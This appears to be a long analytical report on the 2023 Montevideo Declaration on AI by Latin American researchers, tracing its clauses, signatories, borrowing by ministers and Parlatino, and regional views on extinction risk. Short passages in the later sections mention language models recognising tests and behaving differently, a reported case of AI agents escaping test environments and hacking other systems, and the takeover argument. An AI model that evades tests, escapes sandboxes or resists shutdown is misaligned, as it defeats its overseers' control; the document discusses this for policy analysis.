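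Massare describes a debate about firmer measures, such as quotas for human staff or an obligation to retrain people replaced by machines. The declaration includes neither. Schapachnik worried that the effects would be especially strong in Latin America, where many jobs are of poor quality and retraining is difficult. He also thought it no longer mattered whether these systems were really intelligent, because employers don't need perfection and a good enough system can displace people overnight from work they trained for. This is a serious concern about powerful AI, and people can share it without taking a view on whether machines might escape human control.

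The signatories also argue that, because different contexts shape human behaviour, those who design and train models must take cultural diversity into account or risk excluding and diminishing their Latin American heritage. The developers of large models are the ones who could comply, and nearly all of them are outside the region. An outsider could check their compliance by testing how the models perform on regional material, or by looking at where the training text came from if developers published that.

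Benotti told Massare, as an example, that when a search engine completes a query, the culture of its designers has already determined the suggestions. She added that nobody knew how this affected Latin American societies, because there were too few studies and no money for them. By her account, even developers willing to do what the signatories asked could not have found out whether they were doing it.

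In the sentence people quote most, the signatories then call it urgent to integrate the particularities of Latin American cultures into AI technologies for the region. They say these technologies should be created "for and with" Latin Americans, and that developers should value Latin Americans' participation in research and development, not treat them only as producers of raw data or of manual annotation with little added value. *The digital labour of artificial intelligence in Latin America* (Tubaro, Casilli and colleagues, 2025) compares such work in Argentina, Brazil and Venezuela.

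Schapachnik said that if Latin Americans were going to use AI, they did not want to be only consumers or cheap labour. Benotti compared the trade in data to the trade in food, in which the region exports grain and imports prepared meals. She thought people would eventually have to discuss taxing the companies on what they earn from the data.

The declaration asks companies to value participation, but it does not call for a tax or mention payment for data, annotators' wages or a share in profits. The request also covers only AI created for the region, so the developer of a chatbot sold worldwide could argue that it doesn't apply to its product. Still, outsiders can check participation by looking at whether a company has a research team in Bogotá, for example, or whether its papers have Latin American authors.

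### Sovereignty, risk classes and honesty about limits

In the seventh point, the signatories call it essential to strengthen the sovereignty of Latin American countries over the strategic and regulatory questions of AI. They say efforts "like Khipu" to train people at the highest level and develop critical thinking are crucial for that.

The signatories want countries to decide their own plans and rules, but do not ask them to build their own models or data centres. A government could meet this demand while buying every system from California, as long as it understood what it was buying and set the terms. Training people matters because a ministry without anyone who can evaluate a model has to rely on the seller's word.

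It is easy to check whether a country has an AI strategy or law, but having a strategy is only a rough measure of sovereignty because it can be a copy of someone else's. In March 2023, Fundación Vía Libre reported that most countries had no defined strategy. Argentina had begun work on one. Schapachnik recalled a committee that discussed trained people, computing power and ethics before the pandemic interrupted its meetings.

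This point deserves some suspicion, partly because Khipu is the only organisation the signatories name. They presented the text at Khipu, so the sentence is also an appeal for support. That doesn't make it wrong, since a week of advanced lectures probably helps countries with few specialists. Another difficulty is that sovereignty belongs to states, which can misuse it. A government may choose the face-recognition cameras that Fundación Vía Libre objects to. The human rights point limits what such a government may do, but the signatories don't say which principle prevails when a foreign regulator or an international body wants to intervene.

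The declaration closes by proposing to develop criteria and standards for classifying technologies by risk, clearly and transparently, so that governments can adopt policies that protect the common good without blocking the benefits of technological development. This classification would supply the threshold missing from the suspension clause, since systems in the highest risk class would be the ones to suspend. The signatories evidently knew in 2023 that no such scale existed for the region, but they set no date for producing it and assigned nobody to the task. A press release carried by Mediabanco described the proposal as a commitment to generate the criteria, which would have been easier to hold the signatories to than the proposal they signed.

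The European Union's draft AI Act, then under negotiation, also sorted systems by risk and had an "unacceptable" class. The European draft listed forbidden practices, such as social scoring by public authorities, but the Montevideo text gives no examples of any class.

In the declaration's last point, the signatories write that people should consider a technical solution's social value and risks from the moment someone conceives it, with an informed view of Latin America's particular circumstances. People should also analyse and communicate its limitations honestly, without exaggerating its capabilities or making empty promises. Researchers, vendors and officials can all follow this advice, and outsiders can check each claim. For example, if a company advertises that its system reads X-rays with 95% accuracy, a hospital can test it on a thousand of its own images.

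Benotti's remarks to Massare show which limitations she had in mind. Chatbots invent facts that look true and may go on adding convincing details, and researchers often can't explain the errors made by the deep neural networks behind them. The signatories warn against exaggerating what AI can do but not against underestimating it, though underestimating it would mislead a government planning for jobs or security just as badly.

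In the declaration's final sentence, the signatories say they see no social value in technologies that simplify tasks for a few people while creating a high risk to the dignity of many others and limiting their opportunities, resources and rights. They reject the reasoning, which an economist might use, that a large enough gain for a few outweighs the harm to the many. Read literally, the sentence is too strong, because a system that saves surgeons time has some value even if it does harm elsewhere. Read as a rule about whose losses can be traded away, it is a substantive position that many companies would dispute.

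### What any charter would include and what is regional

Université de Montréal's *Declaración de Montreal para un desarrollo responsable de la inteligencia artificial* (2018), a general charter from outside the region, sets out ten principles: well-being, autonomy, privacy, solidarity, democratic participation, equity, diversity, caution, responsibility and sustainable development. The Montevideo Declaration treats well-being, equity, diversity, caution and the environment in much the same way, and those parts are not distinctively Latin American.

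The signatories complain that the region supplies raw data, but their concern is who profits from it and who gets the interesting work. They never mention privacy, consent, data protection or surveillance. They don't mention democratic participation either. KHIPU and Fundación Vía Libre both summarise the declaration as a call for AI that accords with "democratic principles", but the text contains no such phrase. The nearest expression is "the common good".

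The Montevideo text differs from the Montreal one in its treatment of employment, national sovereignty and who gets to do the research, none of which is the subject of a Montreal heading. Its regional character is mostly economic. The organisers of the Deep Learning Indaba could probably sign it if only "Latin American" were changed to "African" throughout. The signatories name no country, indigenous people or language. Their list of differences to respect includes religion and ideology but covers language, race and gender only with "among others", although Benotti spoke to Massare about racial and gender bias, and Mazariegos wrote after the same meeting about indigenous languages that people speak more than they write.

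This vagueness is defensible. A Brazilian computer scientist, a Mexican social researcher and an Argentine digital rights activist can all support "cultural diversity" at short notice. A text that ranked Guaraní against Quechua, or named specific companies, would have taken months, and some of them would not have signed it. But we can infer little from their signatures about what they would do with a limited budget.

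### Who signed

Fundación Vía Libre's list of prominent signatories, published on 14 March, begins with three foreigners: Norvig, then a researcher at Google; Stuart Russell, Norvig's co-author on the standard AI textbook; and Moshe Vardi, an American computer scientist known for work on logic. KHIPU's account of the programme includes Norvig but neither Russell nor Vardi, so those two seem to have signed without attending the meeting. Russell's signature also shows that a person can sign the declaration and take the danger of uncontrollable machines seriously, since the pause letter cites his book on that subject.

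The regional names come from five countries:

- **Argentina:** Benotti and Laura Alonso Alemany of the National University of Córdoba, and Beatriz Busaniche of Fundación Vía Libre itself
- **Brazil:** Sandra Avila of the State University of Campinas
- **Chile:** Jocelyn Dunstan of the Pontifical Catholic University
- **Mexico:** Paola Ricaurte of the Tecnológico de Monterrey
- **Uruguay:** Federico Lecumberry and María Inés Fariello of the Universidad de la República

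Scrollini, also on the list, belonged to ILDA, a regional open data organisation. Schapachnik signed too, according to Massare. None of the people the foundation named is from Colombia, Peru, Central America or the Caribbean, though it also mentions dozens of other experts, and survey replies had come from several of those places.

Everyone on this short list except Norvig works at a university or a civil-society organisation. Norvig, a Google employee, signed as an individual, so his signature doesn't bind the company. Nobody on the list could have put the declaration's point on employment into practice or suspended a commercial product, so the text had to appeal to others.

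Sources differ on how many people signed. Fundación Vía Libre wrote of more than 100 specialists, as did the press release on Mediabanco, which described them as coming from Latin America and the rest of the world. The organisers also give "more than 100" on their page for the 2025 meeting and on the home page advertising the 2027 one, but in their report on the 2023 meeting they put the number at over 200 Khipu participants.

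The two figures probably date from different times. "More than 100" goes back to the first days after the presentation, and the organisers seem to have copied it from one web page to the next without recounting. They kept the signing form open, so "over 200" is presumably a later tally. Both figures could be correct at once, but organisers with 200 signatures would not normally report "more than 100". None of these accounts gives an exact number or a closing date. The organisers also archived the full letter on Zenodo, an open repository for research documents, as record 8208793, which keeps a fixed copy of the text separate from their own changing pages.

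If Russell and Vardi signed without attending, "participants" does not refer only to people who were at the meeting. The Uruguayan government expected about 350 people at Khipu, including speakers. If about 200 of them signed the declaration, they were a majority of the meeting. If the number was closer to 100, and some of those signatories did not attend, then more than two-thirds of the people at Khipu did not sign, whether because they disagreed, had no time, or never saw the form.

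## What governments and parliaments took from the declaration

The declaration's signatories had no power over policy, but officials soon borrowed their sentences. On 23 and 24 October 2023, seven months after Khipu's closing event, ministers and senior officials held the region's first summit on the ethics of AI in Santiago, Chile. They credited the researchers twice in the text they issued. Radio Nuevo Mundo's *Chile liderará iniciativa de gobernanza de inteligencia artificial en América Latina* (2023) reports that 20 countries signed. The online magazine Portus lists them, including Argentina, Brazil, Mexico, Cuba, Venezuela, Jamaica and Saint Lucia. These governments agree on very little, but they all accepted some of the researchers' sentences.

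### The two passages the ministers borrowed

The *Declaración de Santiago* credits the researchers' text in two of its eight footnotes. The other six refer to UN or UNESCO documents, so the researchers' text is the only source from outside the UN system. The footnotes give its title, city and date but not its authors, so a reader who had never heard of Khipu would probably take it for another agreement between governments.

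The first passage calls for creating AI "for and with" the people of the region and not using them merely as suppliers of raw data and cheap annotation. The ministers kept 48 of the 52 Spanish words in the researchers' sentence, in the same order. They replaced "Latin Americans" with "the people of the region", a sensible change since Jamaica and Suriname were also taking part. They also removed *cabalmente* ("fully"), which had described how developers should integrate the region's cultures, and added a phrase about taking national and regional priorities and capacities into account. These last two edits weaken the demand, and a science ministry without money can now reply that it did what its capacities allowed.

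The second passage is the list of differences to respect, from cultural to religious. The researchers wrote that AI in use "must" comply with human rights, respect these differences and not reinforce stereotypes. The ministers attached the list to a sentence praising human rights law and UNESCO's Recommendation on the Ethics of AI as a framework for judging what AI does to people. The wording survived but the obligation did not, because the new sentence only describes a good framework. The grammar still shows the change, since the ministers turned "respect" and "represent" into gerunds but left "not reinforce" in the infinitive that the researchers' "must" had required.

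Both passages are in the preamble, before the ministers' eleven points and their decisions. The ministers decided to set up a working group to prepare an intergovernmental council on AI, chose Chile to lead it, and agreed to consider asking UNESCO and the development bank CAF to support it for two years. None of these decisions comes from the researchers' text.

### What the ministers left out

The Santiago text has no clause on suspending technologies. The ministers accepted that companies and public bodies should assess AI's adverse effects and prevent, mitigate or repair them under each country's own laws. They also agreed to "start an analysis" of whether new legal frameworks were necessary, weighing regulation in advance against innovation.

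The ministers called monitoring AI's impact on workers a priority and saw a need to consider protection and intervention where justified. They singled out young people, whom the researchers had not mentioned. But they dropped the researchers' demand that productivity gains lead directly to better working conditions, which was the part a trade union could have used in a negotiation.

The researchers wrote of strengthening countries' sovereignty, while the ministers hoped that "coordinated positions" would bring "autonomy and independence" in decisions about AI. The terms may be close in meaning, because the researchers, too, meant the power to decide, though they were writing about each country's power and the ministers about countries acting together. The ministers did not explain the change of word. They had called for more investment in the region two points earlier, and "autonomy" may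 have seemed less likely to worry investors, but this is a guess.

The ministers also left out the proposal to classify technologies by risk and the plea not to exaggerate what AI can do. But they covered several subjects missing from the researchers' declaration, including privacy, data protection, gender equality, and the situation of indigenous and Afro-descendant peoples. Much of this follows UNESCO's Recommendation, which they cite throughout.

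The Recommendation also makes Khipu's influence harder to estimate. The Santiago text would very likely have included human rights, cultural diversity and sustainability even without the Montevideo declaration. The researchers clearly added the complaint about raw data and low-value annotation. That complaint is also easy for a minister to endorse, since most of the firms that would have to change their behaviour are foreign.

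### The Latin American Parliament kept the harder clauses

Legislators went further in July 2024 at a conference on AI in Panama City, held at the seat of Parlatino, the Latin American and Caribbean Parliament. They adopted a two-page text, Parlatino's *Declaración*, which doesn't mention Khipu or the researchers. Parlatino is an assembly of members of the region's national parliaments and can't pass binding laws.

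The legislators still plainly used the researchers' text. They want to strengthen sovereignty "with respect to the strategic and regulatory questions" of AI, which is the researchers' phrase. They also list the same benefits in the same order: quality of life, then working, economic and health conditions, then general well-being. Two groups are unlikely to have written the same list independently. The legislators cannot have taken these sentences from the Santiago text, because the ministers had left them out. They must have worked from the researchers' page or a copy of it, such as the Argentine draft resolution in which Vargas Matyi had reproduced all seven points.

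| Researchers' clause | Santiago ministers, 2023 | Parlatino, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Put AI at the service of people | General references to well-being | Nearly word for word |
| Respect differences, avoid stereotypes | Nearly word for word, with credit | Shortened |
| Suspend technologies with unacceptable risks | Absent | Close to the original, as a task for regulation |
| Turn productivity gains into better jobs | Monitor the effects on workers | Reworded |
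| Create AI with people of the region | Nearly word for word, with credit | Absent |
| Strengthen sovereignty | "Autonomy and independence" | Nearly word for word |
| Classify technologies by risk | Absent | Absent |

The legislators' version of the suspension clause is in some ways better than the original. The researchers had named no authority to put the clause into practice, and the legislators assigned this to regulation. They removed the word "even", which makes suspension an ordinary option alongside prevention and early detection. They also wrote of dangers "considered" unacceptable, which at least implies that someone must make that judgment. And they referred to suspending systems or technologies themselves, while the researchers had referred only to suspending their implementation.

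Other edits were careless. The legislators merged the researchers' separate demands on harm to people and harm to the environment into a request for "no or minimal" impact on both. Read literally, this means AI should hardly affect anyone, which contradicts the legislators' own hope that it will improve health and working conditions. They also listed productivity among the benefits AI should bring to employment, whereas the researchers had said that workers should get a share of productivity gains.

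The legislators also warned that autonomous weapons seriously endanger peace and called for an international convention on AI. Their statement is the strongest official version of the researchers' position, but their assembly has the least power to carry it out. Supporting suspension is easier for the assembly because it will never have to suspend anything itself.

### The ministers' later texts and the word "sovereignty"

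At their second summit on the ethics of AI, in October 2024, ministers praised the Santiago text for laying the foundations of the regional process but repeated neither of the two passages borrowed from the researchers. They mentioned "digital sovereignty" once in their declaration, as something the new roadmap would strengthen. They also stressed each country's power to set its own policies according to its interests, which is close to what the researchers meant by sovereignty, though nothing in the wording suggests that the ministers copied it. They thanked "domestic actors" for contributing to the regional debate but did not name them, so it is unclear whether they meant to include Khipu's organisers.

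By the third summit, in Santo Domingo on 25 and 26 June 2026, even the word "sovereignty" had disappeared. Federico Lecumberry, a signatory of the Montevideo Declaration and a member of Khipu's steering committee, noted this in *Latin America unites on ethical AI roadmap* (2026), an article by the news service SciDev.Net. He had not attended the summit but welcomed the agreement and its emphasis on disinformation. According to the article, he understands sovereignty to mean making use of knowledge generated by and for the region. The declaration uses the word more narrowly. Luciana Benotti, another signatory who had not attended, told SciDev.Net that AI was worsening the exploitation of workers and making it harder for graduates to find junior jobs in technology, and that regional coordination on this was very necessary.

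The ministers in Santo Domingo committed to more concrete work than their predecessors had. OECD's *Santo Domingo Declaration* (2026), a summary in the organisation's policy catalogue, lists a regional group of specialists in disinformation, a playbook for responding to incidents, an online course on gender in AI policy and a standard for regional data infrastructure, all within twelve months. The list includes neither a scale for classifying technologies by risk nor a procedure for suspending them. It covers employment in a strand on talent and the future of work, but leaves out the researchers' demand. UNESCO's *Latin America and the Caribbean Consolidate a Regional Roadmap* (2026) begins its history of the process with governments, crediting the summits of 2023 and 2024 with laying the foundation for the shared agenda.

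Governments have meanwhile taken up sovereignty in other forums. On 3 November 2026, ministers from the Ibero-American countries, which include Spain and Portugal, approved a "Madrid Declaration" that commits to technological sovereignty and to putting technology at the service of people, according to ABC Color's *Iberoamérica crea una alianza para impulsar una inteligencia artificial propia* (2026). A month later in São Paulo, delegates from 24 states adopted a digital agenda through 2028 that makes digital sovereignty a regional priority, as La Estrella de Panamá's *América Latina pacta su hoja de ruta hacia la soberanía digital* reports. Marco Llinás of CEPAL, the UN commission that coordinates the agenda, said in ABC Color's *América Latina y el Caribe buscan estrechar la colaboración para dar impulso* (2026) that sovereignty means countries are better able to decide, understand the technology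 they buy, and avoid depending on their suppliers. The signatories of the Montevideo Declaration could accept almost all of that. But neither newspaper reports any reference to the researchers, and officials could have found the idea in many other places.

The word also seems to lose votes. Argentina and Paraguay dissociated themselves from the Madrid text, and Costa Rica objected to a paragraph on digital governance in the São Paulo agenda because it thought the wording could help fragment the internet. All three countries had been in Santiago, where the ministers settled for "autonomy and independence". Perhaps the milder phrase made unanimity possible. But governments and their positions can change in three years, and Argentina and Paraguay may have objected to something else in the Madrid text.

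### Argentina, where the declaration came closest to policy

Governments can easily repeat a sentence from the declaration, so a better measure of its influence is whether officials did anything they would not otherwise have done. Argentina is the most likely place to find such action, because some of the declaration's most active signatories work there. One of them, Fernando Schapachnik, was running the Fundación Sadosky, a computing-policy body, at the time.

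Deputy Brenda Vargas Matyi had asked the Chamber of Deputies to declare the text "of interest". On 5 September 2023, the committee on science and technology recommended approval, with 17 deputies signing. The committee changed the wording to an expression of *beneplácito*, or satisfaction, citing "more adequate" legislative technique, according to the Cámara de Diputados de la Nación's *Orden del día Nº 740* (2023). Either wording would have honoured the researchers' text without having legal effect or committing the deputies to follow any part of it.

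Even this seems to have stalled. Deputies had until 18 September to object to the committee's report, number 740. The chamber met the next day and passed six uncontested bills in one batch, but the Cámara de Diputados de la Nación's *Reunión 7ª* (2023) has no vote on the report. It was not on the agenda for 10 October either, though the chamber did approve the national science plan for 2030 that day, which was report 741 from the same committee, by 156 votes with two abstentions. Late in the sitting, deputies also congratulated a school robotics team from Mendoza and the winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, and then lost their quorum. La Voz's *Diputados sancionó la ley de alquileres*, a newspaper account of the day, mentions both congratulations but not Montevideo.

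Germán Martínez, who led the request for each of these sittings, had signed the committee's report on the declaration, so hostility is an unlikely explanation. More probably, nobody thought the resolution urgent in the weeks before a presidential election. It is unclear whether the full chamber approved it at a later sitting. Until a record of such a vote is found, it is safe to say only that a committee of the Chamber of Deputies endorsed the declaration.

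The deputies did pay attention to the researchers. In late September, the chamber's scientific advisory office held a day of talks on AI legislation, and the deputies present included Martínez and Danya Tavela, another of the 17. La Voz's *Se realizó en Diputados una jornada sobre inteligencia artificial* lists Laura Alonso Alemany, who signed the declaration, and Victoria Dumas of the Fundación Sadosky among the speakers. In the debate on the science plan, the deputy Mara Brawer named the foundation as one of the bodies that had helped prepare the plan (Cámara de Diputados de la Nación, 2023).

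This apparent influence on policy is hard to credit to the declaration. Brawer said that the consultations had taken three years, so most of them came before Khipu's 2023 meeting. The foundation took part because of its expertise in computing, and would have done so even if Schapachnik had not signed. Alonso Alemany, a specialist in language processing at a large public university, was also a natural choice of speaker. At most, the declaration gave people who already had access to officials a text to hand them.

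Javier Milei, who sat in the chamber that September, became president in December 2023, and his government dissociated itself from the Madrid text three years later. UNESCO's Gisselle Burbano told SciDev.Net that what counts is how many countries turn their commitments into concrete public policies, not how many documents they produce. The Montevideo Declaration has clearly influenced documents, but so far no policy can be traced to it.

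## How the region's researchers answer warnings of human extinction

In May 2023, Massare presented the Montevideo Declaration in the South American edition of *Le Monde diplomatique* as Latin America's response to the pause letter signed by Elon Musk and many others. It could not have been a response, because the pause letter is dated 22 March 2023 and ministers dated the Montevideo Declaration to 10 March in a footnote to the *Declaración de Santiago*.

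The researchers wrote the declaration before the letter existed, but it is easy to mistake for a reply. Both texts came out in the same month, and the letter was the bigger news by the time Massare's article appeared, with remarks from two of the declaration's signatories. If the researchers had been replying to the letter, their silence on losing control of civilisation would look like a deliberate rejection of that danger. Because they were not, it is very weak evidence of what they thought about extinction. What individuals said and signed afterwards is better evidence.

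### The three texts compared

Massare also wrote that both groups worry about uncontrolled development, and that the researchers go "a little further" by adding human rights, cultural differences and sovereignty. That is true of those subjects, but the pause letter's signatories go much further on the training of powerful systems.

| | Montevideo Declaration | Pause letter | Extinction statement |
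|---|---|---|---|
| Feared harm | Inequality, stereotypes, lost jobs, environmental damage, harm to people's dignity | Propaganda, lost jobs, nonhuman minds that replace people, loss of control of civilisation | Human extinction |
| Trigger for action | A risk that is "unacceptable", with no definition | Training a system more powerful than GPT-4 | None |
| Who must act | "We", meaning at least researchers and developers | All AI laboratories, then governments if the laboratories fail | Nobody in particular |
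| Remedy | Prevention, early detection, suspension, classes of risk | A public pause, shared safety rules, outside audits, new regulators | Making the risk a global priority |
| Duration | No limit | At least six months | None |

The two remedies differ most in what triggers them. The pause letter's signatories would act when a developer trains a system above a certain level of capability, whatever its purpose, while the declaration's signatories would act when the use of a system is too risky, however weak the system is. A face-recognition program far simpler than GPT-4 could be suspended under the declaration but not the pause, and a training run many times larger than GPT-4's could be halted under the pause but not the declaration. A government could adopt both remedies without contradiction, since one applies to training and the other to use.

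Other parts of the Future of Life Institute's pause letter are closer to the regional researchers' views than Massare's account suggests. Two of its four central questions are about propaganda and jobs. Its signatories also want developers to justify their confidence in a system more thoroughly when its possible effects are larger, a graded rule similar to the risk classes proposed in Montevideo. They insist that "unelected tech leaders" should not make such decisions, and a supporter of Latin American sovereignty could agree. The difference is over who should decide instead, since the governments that the signatories wanted to step in were in practice the few with laboratories building such systems on their territory.

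The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, which warns of extinction, is harder to compare because it is only one sentence long. The organisers kept it short deliberately, explaining in their introduction that people can find it difficult to voice concern about the most severe risks. They wanted to make this easier and show how many experts shared the concern. Nothing in the statement conflicts with the declaration, and at least two people signed both.

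### Who signed more than one

Fundación Vía Libre lists Stuart Russell among the declaration's prominent signatories, and he also signed the pause letter and the Center for AI Safety's extinction statement. Peter Norvig signed the declaration and the extinction statement but is not on the pause letter's list of prominent names. Moshe Vardi signed the declaration and the pause letter but is not among the 50 people shown on the Center for AI Safety's page.

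These lists name only some signatories, so a missing name is weaker evidence than a listed one. The Future of Life Institute describes its list as a sample, and by 5 May 2023 it had 27,565 signatures to choose from. Russell's and Norvig's signatures on the extinction statement are reliable because the Center for AI Safety confirmed each signatory by email or in person.

All three men work in the United States. Neither of the other two lists includes any of the nine regional researchers and activists named by Fundación Vía Libre, or anyone else at a Latin American institution, although the pause letter's sample has more than 100 names and includes professors in South Africa, Greece and Hong Kong. The region's researchers may have disagreed with the warnings, or nobody may have asked them, or organisers in California and Massachusetts may not have recognised their names as prominent. Although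 a signature is decent evidence of agreement, there are too many possible reasons for not signing to infer disagreement.

The same gap appears in a later text, *The Manhattan Declaration on Inclusive Global Scientific Understanding of Artificial Intelligence*, which Bengio, Nelson and colleagues (2024) issued in September 2024 during the United Nations General Assembly. The signatories promise to consider long-term effects, including "potential major global risks", without discounting present harms. They also call for researchers everywhere to take part. The 21 signatories include people at institutions in Senegal, Morocco, India, South Korea and New Zealand, but nobody at a Latin American institution.

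Russell is a Berkeley professor, so his view that present harms and extinction both deserve attention is not evidence of a Latin American consensus.

### What researchers in the region have said

Paola Ricaurte of the Tecnológico de Monterrey in Mexico, who signed the declaration, gives the fullest account of the view that present harms come first. In TecScience's *What's Reflected Online Is Not a Mirror of Who We Are*, an interview published by her university, she says one of her "existential worries" is that Latin America is not seriously discussing lithium, water and how to sustain life in the near future, even though the technology industry depends on exploiting the region's natural resources. On this view, AI threatens people's survival through the extraction of those resources, regardless of the systems' goals or intelligence.

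Ricaurte also points to systems already in use, such as police software that predicts who might commit a crime and ends up criminalising young people, and systems for preventing teenage pregnancy that officials use to police women's bodies. She says such cases have already occurred in countries including Argentina and Brazil. At a 2026 Vatican conference on AI, where she was the only Latin American among eight invited experts, she spoke about people who lose a job, credit, healthcare or their freedom because of biased systems, and people who die because of AI in war (González, 2026). She proposes strict regulation, public investment and treating AI as a public good.

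Ricaurte is talking about deaths, so her concerns shouldn't be classed as mild ones about fairness. But she doesn't discuss the extinction argument in either interview, so we know what she puts first and can only guess what she would say about extinction. She is also a scholar of media and digital culture, so we can't infer from her opinion what people who train models think.

Remarks to Massare by the Argentine computer scientists Fernando Schapachnik and Luciana Benotti appeared about six weeks after the pause letter. Schapachnik wanted a regional strategy because AI was having effects "right now" and could deepen existing inequalities. Benotti complained about opaque errors and about releasing products to see what happens. Her complaints are closer to those of the letter's signatories, who wrote that not even the creators of powerful systems can understand, predict or reliably control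 them. She drew no conclusion about human survival from this, but the claim that developers don't understand their own systems is one of the main premises of the extinction argument.

The charge that talk of extinction flatters the firms is easier to find outside the region. The linguist Emily Bender made a related charge on the day of the extinction statement. Schapachnik and Benotti object instead to inflated promises. Schapachnik told Massare that the region did not want companies to throw generative AI at it as though it were the solution to everything, and Benotti called ChatGPT a solution in search of a problem. Someone who distrusts a company's promises will probably distrust its warnings too, but neither of them says so.

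At least one Brazilian thinks both kinds of danger deserve attention. Edson Prestes, a professor at the Federal University of Rio Grande do Sul who has served on a UN panel on digital cooperation, signed the call for AI "red lines" as an individual. Red lines are limits that no developer or government should cross. Like the declaration's suspension clause, they can apply to a surveillance system or to a machine that copies itself without permission. Prestes's signature is evidence that he supports such limits, but it doesn't show which danger he would rank higher.

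The organisers of LANAIS, the regional AI safety network, treat catastrophic risk as real and urgent. None of the declaration's signatories quoted above takes this position.

Federico Lecumberry in Uruguay has commented publicly on the declaration's themes, but his 2026 remarks were about sovereignty and disinformation. Jocelyn Dunstan in Chile and Sandra Avila in Brazil also signed the declaration. Their signatures commit them to suspending technologies with unacceptable risks, but don't show whether they think extinction is one of those risks.

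### Testing like medicines, and machines that are good enough

Schapachnik suggested to Massare that AI systems be validated before release, as medicines are. His example was bias, but the proposal bears on the extinction warnings more than he may have intended. A regulator that can demand evidence before release can ask for it about any risk, including whether a model helps people make biological weapons or resists being switched off. The regulator he wants for present harms would therefore give a government most of what it needs to deal with several severe ones.

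The comparison with medicines has limits, especially for severe risks. A drug is the same molecule in the trial and in the pharmacy, but a language model may recognise a test and behave differently in it. Approval before release also comes too late if the harm happens inside the laboratory. According to a Reuters account of a Bloomberg report (December 2026), both Anthropic and OpenAI have disclosed that AI agents got out of test environments and hacked other systems. A rule that begins at training, like the pause letter's, would work for this kind of risk, but Schapachnik's would not.

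His other remark was that "good enough" systems can replace workers whether or not they are really intelligent. He was talking about jobs, but the point also rebuts a popular reply to the extinction warnings, that a language model only predicts words and has no understanding. The extinction argument requires only a system that is good at making plans and carrying them out, and that pursues something its developers did not intend. Such a system need not be conscious or understand anything, just as a chess program can beat grandmasters without knowing what a chessboard is.

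AI could replace call centre workers at a much lower level of reliability than it would need for a takeover. A chatbot that handles most complaints tolerably can put people out of work even if it fails badly on the rest. To escape human control, a system would have to succeed repeatedly against people trying to stop it, and one bad failure might expose it. This is a fair reason to expect job losses sooner, but not to think that AI can't become reliable enough for a takeover.

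### How common these views are

A handful of quotations can't show what the region's machine learning researchers think as a group. A survey would help if it included a direct question about extinction and reported how many Latin Americans answered. The survey conducted before the declaration had no question about extinction.

*Mitigating Catastrophic AI-Risks* (Ebner, Jamal and colleagues, 2026), a student research project at the Geneva Graduate Institute, reports a survey and interviews on catastrophic AI risk, with Latin America as the main case. The respondents were governance experts, so the study is not direct evidence of what the region's machine learning researchers think. The experts regarded catastrophic AI risk as serious and urgent. They ranked military use as the most severe danger, followed by disruption to society, such as economic upheaval and disinformation. They mostly linked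 these risks to slow governments, weak institutions and a lack of democratic control.

The study uses "catastrophic" for risks ranging from loss of control over AI to damage to infrastructure and conflict between states, so a respondent could call catastrophic risk urgent and still consider extinction absurd. The executive summary does not say how many people responded or how many of them were Latin American. The result is suggestive at best, but it counts against the simple view that experts who study the region's problems consider catastrophe a foreign preoccupation.

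The posters from the 2025 meeting in Santiago are better evidence on machine learning researchers, though they show what people work on, not what they believe. Khipu's *Poster Sessions 2025* (2025) has 135 entries but 133 works, because two appear twice. The count below puts each work in one row, by the main subject of its title and abstract. Works about the bias, ethics or safety of AI itself go in those rows whatever their field, so a study of attacks on a model that diagnoses Alzheimer's disease counts as safety and security, not medicine.

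| Subject | Works | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine, biology and the brain | 37 | 28% |
| Language, speech and documents | 24 | 18% |
| General machine learning methods | 20 | 15% |
| Environment, farming, energy and satellite images | 16 | 12% |
| Other applications, such as schools, commerce and music | 15 | 11% |
| Bias, ethics and teaching about AI | 11 | 8% |
| Physics and astronomy | 6 | 5% |
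| Safety, security and robustness of AI systems | 4 | 3% |

Another reader might classify ten works differently but would not find many more on safety. Of the four safety works, two test medical models with inputs altered to make them fail, and one, by Enrique Chaparro, covers good engineering practice for securing machine learning systems. Only the fourth, a poster by Matías Grinberg, Carlos Giudice and Pablo Lorenzatto, deals with risks that arise from a model's own behaviour. It reviews ways to look inside a language model and edit it so that it stops behaving in unintended or harmful ways. No abstract in the listing mentions human extinction.

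At least eight posters in other rows try to explain how a model reaches its answers. For example, one analyses how a translation system follows Greek sign language, and another identifies which layers of GPT-2 resolve ambiguous words as people do. The researchers don't present this as safety research. But the extinction argument rests partly on the claim that developers can't check what their systems are pursuing, and methods for explaining models are one way to work on that problem. The region may therefore have more people with relevant skills than the bottom row suggests.

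Several signatories of the declaration also published research. Benotti, Laura Alonso Alemany, Beatriz Busaniche and colleagues described a course in Argentina for 400 high-school teachers and 6,000 students, who test language models for stereotypes and produce data that others can use to check for them. They proposed extending it to Brazil, Mexico, Chile and Uruguay. Lecumberry and María Inés Fariello had worked on predicting the traits of yeast and wheat from their genes, and Avila on how to choose among pre-trained models. Only the course directly addresses the harms in the declaration. People who sign statements about AI usually return to their own research, and most signatories of the extinction statement presumably did too.

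Students choose topics for which they can get data, hardware and a supervisor, so a low share for safety is not evidence that the region's researchers dismiss it. General machine learning meetings elsewhere also have far more work on applications than on catastrophic risk, and nobody can say whether Khipu's 3% is unusual without counting the work at one of those meetings by the same rule.

The meeting also included a panel on AI governance, which might have been the natural place to discuss the warnings. Khipu's *Closing Event 2025* (2025) lists it for 50 minutes on the last afternoon. The programme names all six speakers in the talks before and after the panel, but it lists no panellists and no topic beyond the title. A session on safety at the São Paulo meeting in April 2027 would be better evidence of interest than anything in the 2025 programme.

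### The argument for putting present harms first

Nobody in the region seems to have set out the argument for present harms step by step. A fair reconstruction from Ricaurte, Schapachnik, Benotti and Bender has five premises:

1. AI systems already in use harm people in Latin America.
2. Extinction caused by AI is speculative, and nobody can say how likely it is.
3. Attention, money and experts are scarce, so effort spent on one danger is lost to the other.
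4. Talk of extinction makes AI firms look powerful and distracts people from what the firms are doing now.
5. Latin Americans can reduce the present harms but have almost no influence over the systems that might cause extinction.

Therefore, the region's researchers and governments should deal with present harms first.

The first premise, that AI is already doing harm, holds, although, as Benotti complained in 2023, there are too few studies to say how much. But Schapachnik was forecasting when he warned that good enough systems would displace trained workers. By 2026 Benotti was saying that AI was making it harder for graduates to find junior jobs in technology. If she is right, part of his forecast has started to come true within three years. People who put present harms first have been relying on predictions too, quite reasonably, and can't reject the other side's warnings merely for being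 predictions.

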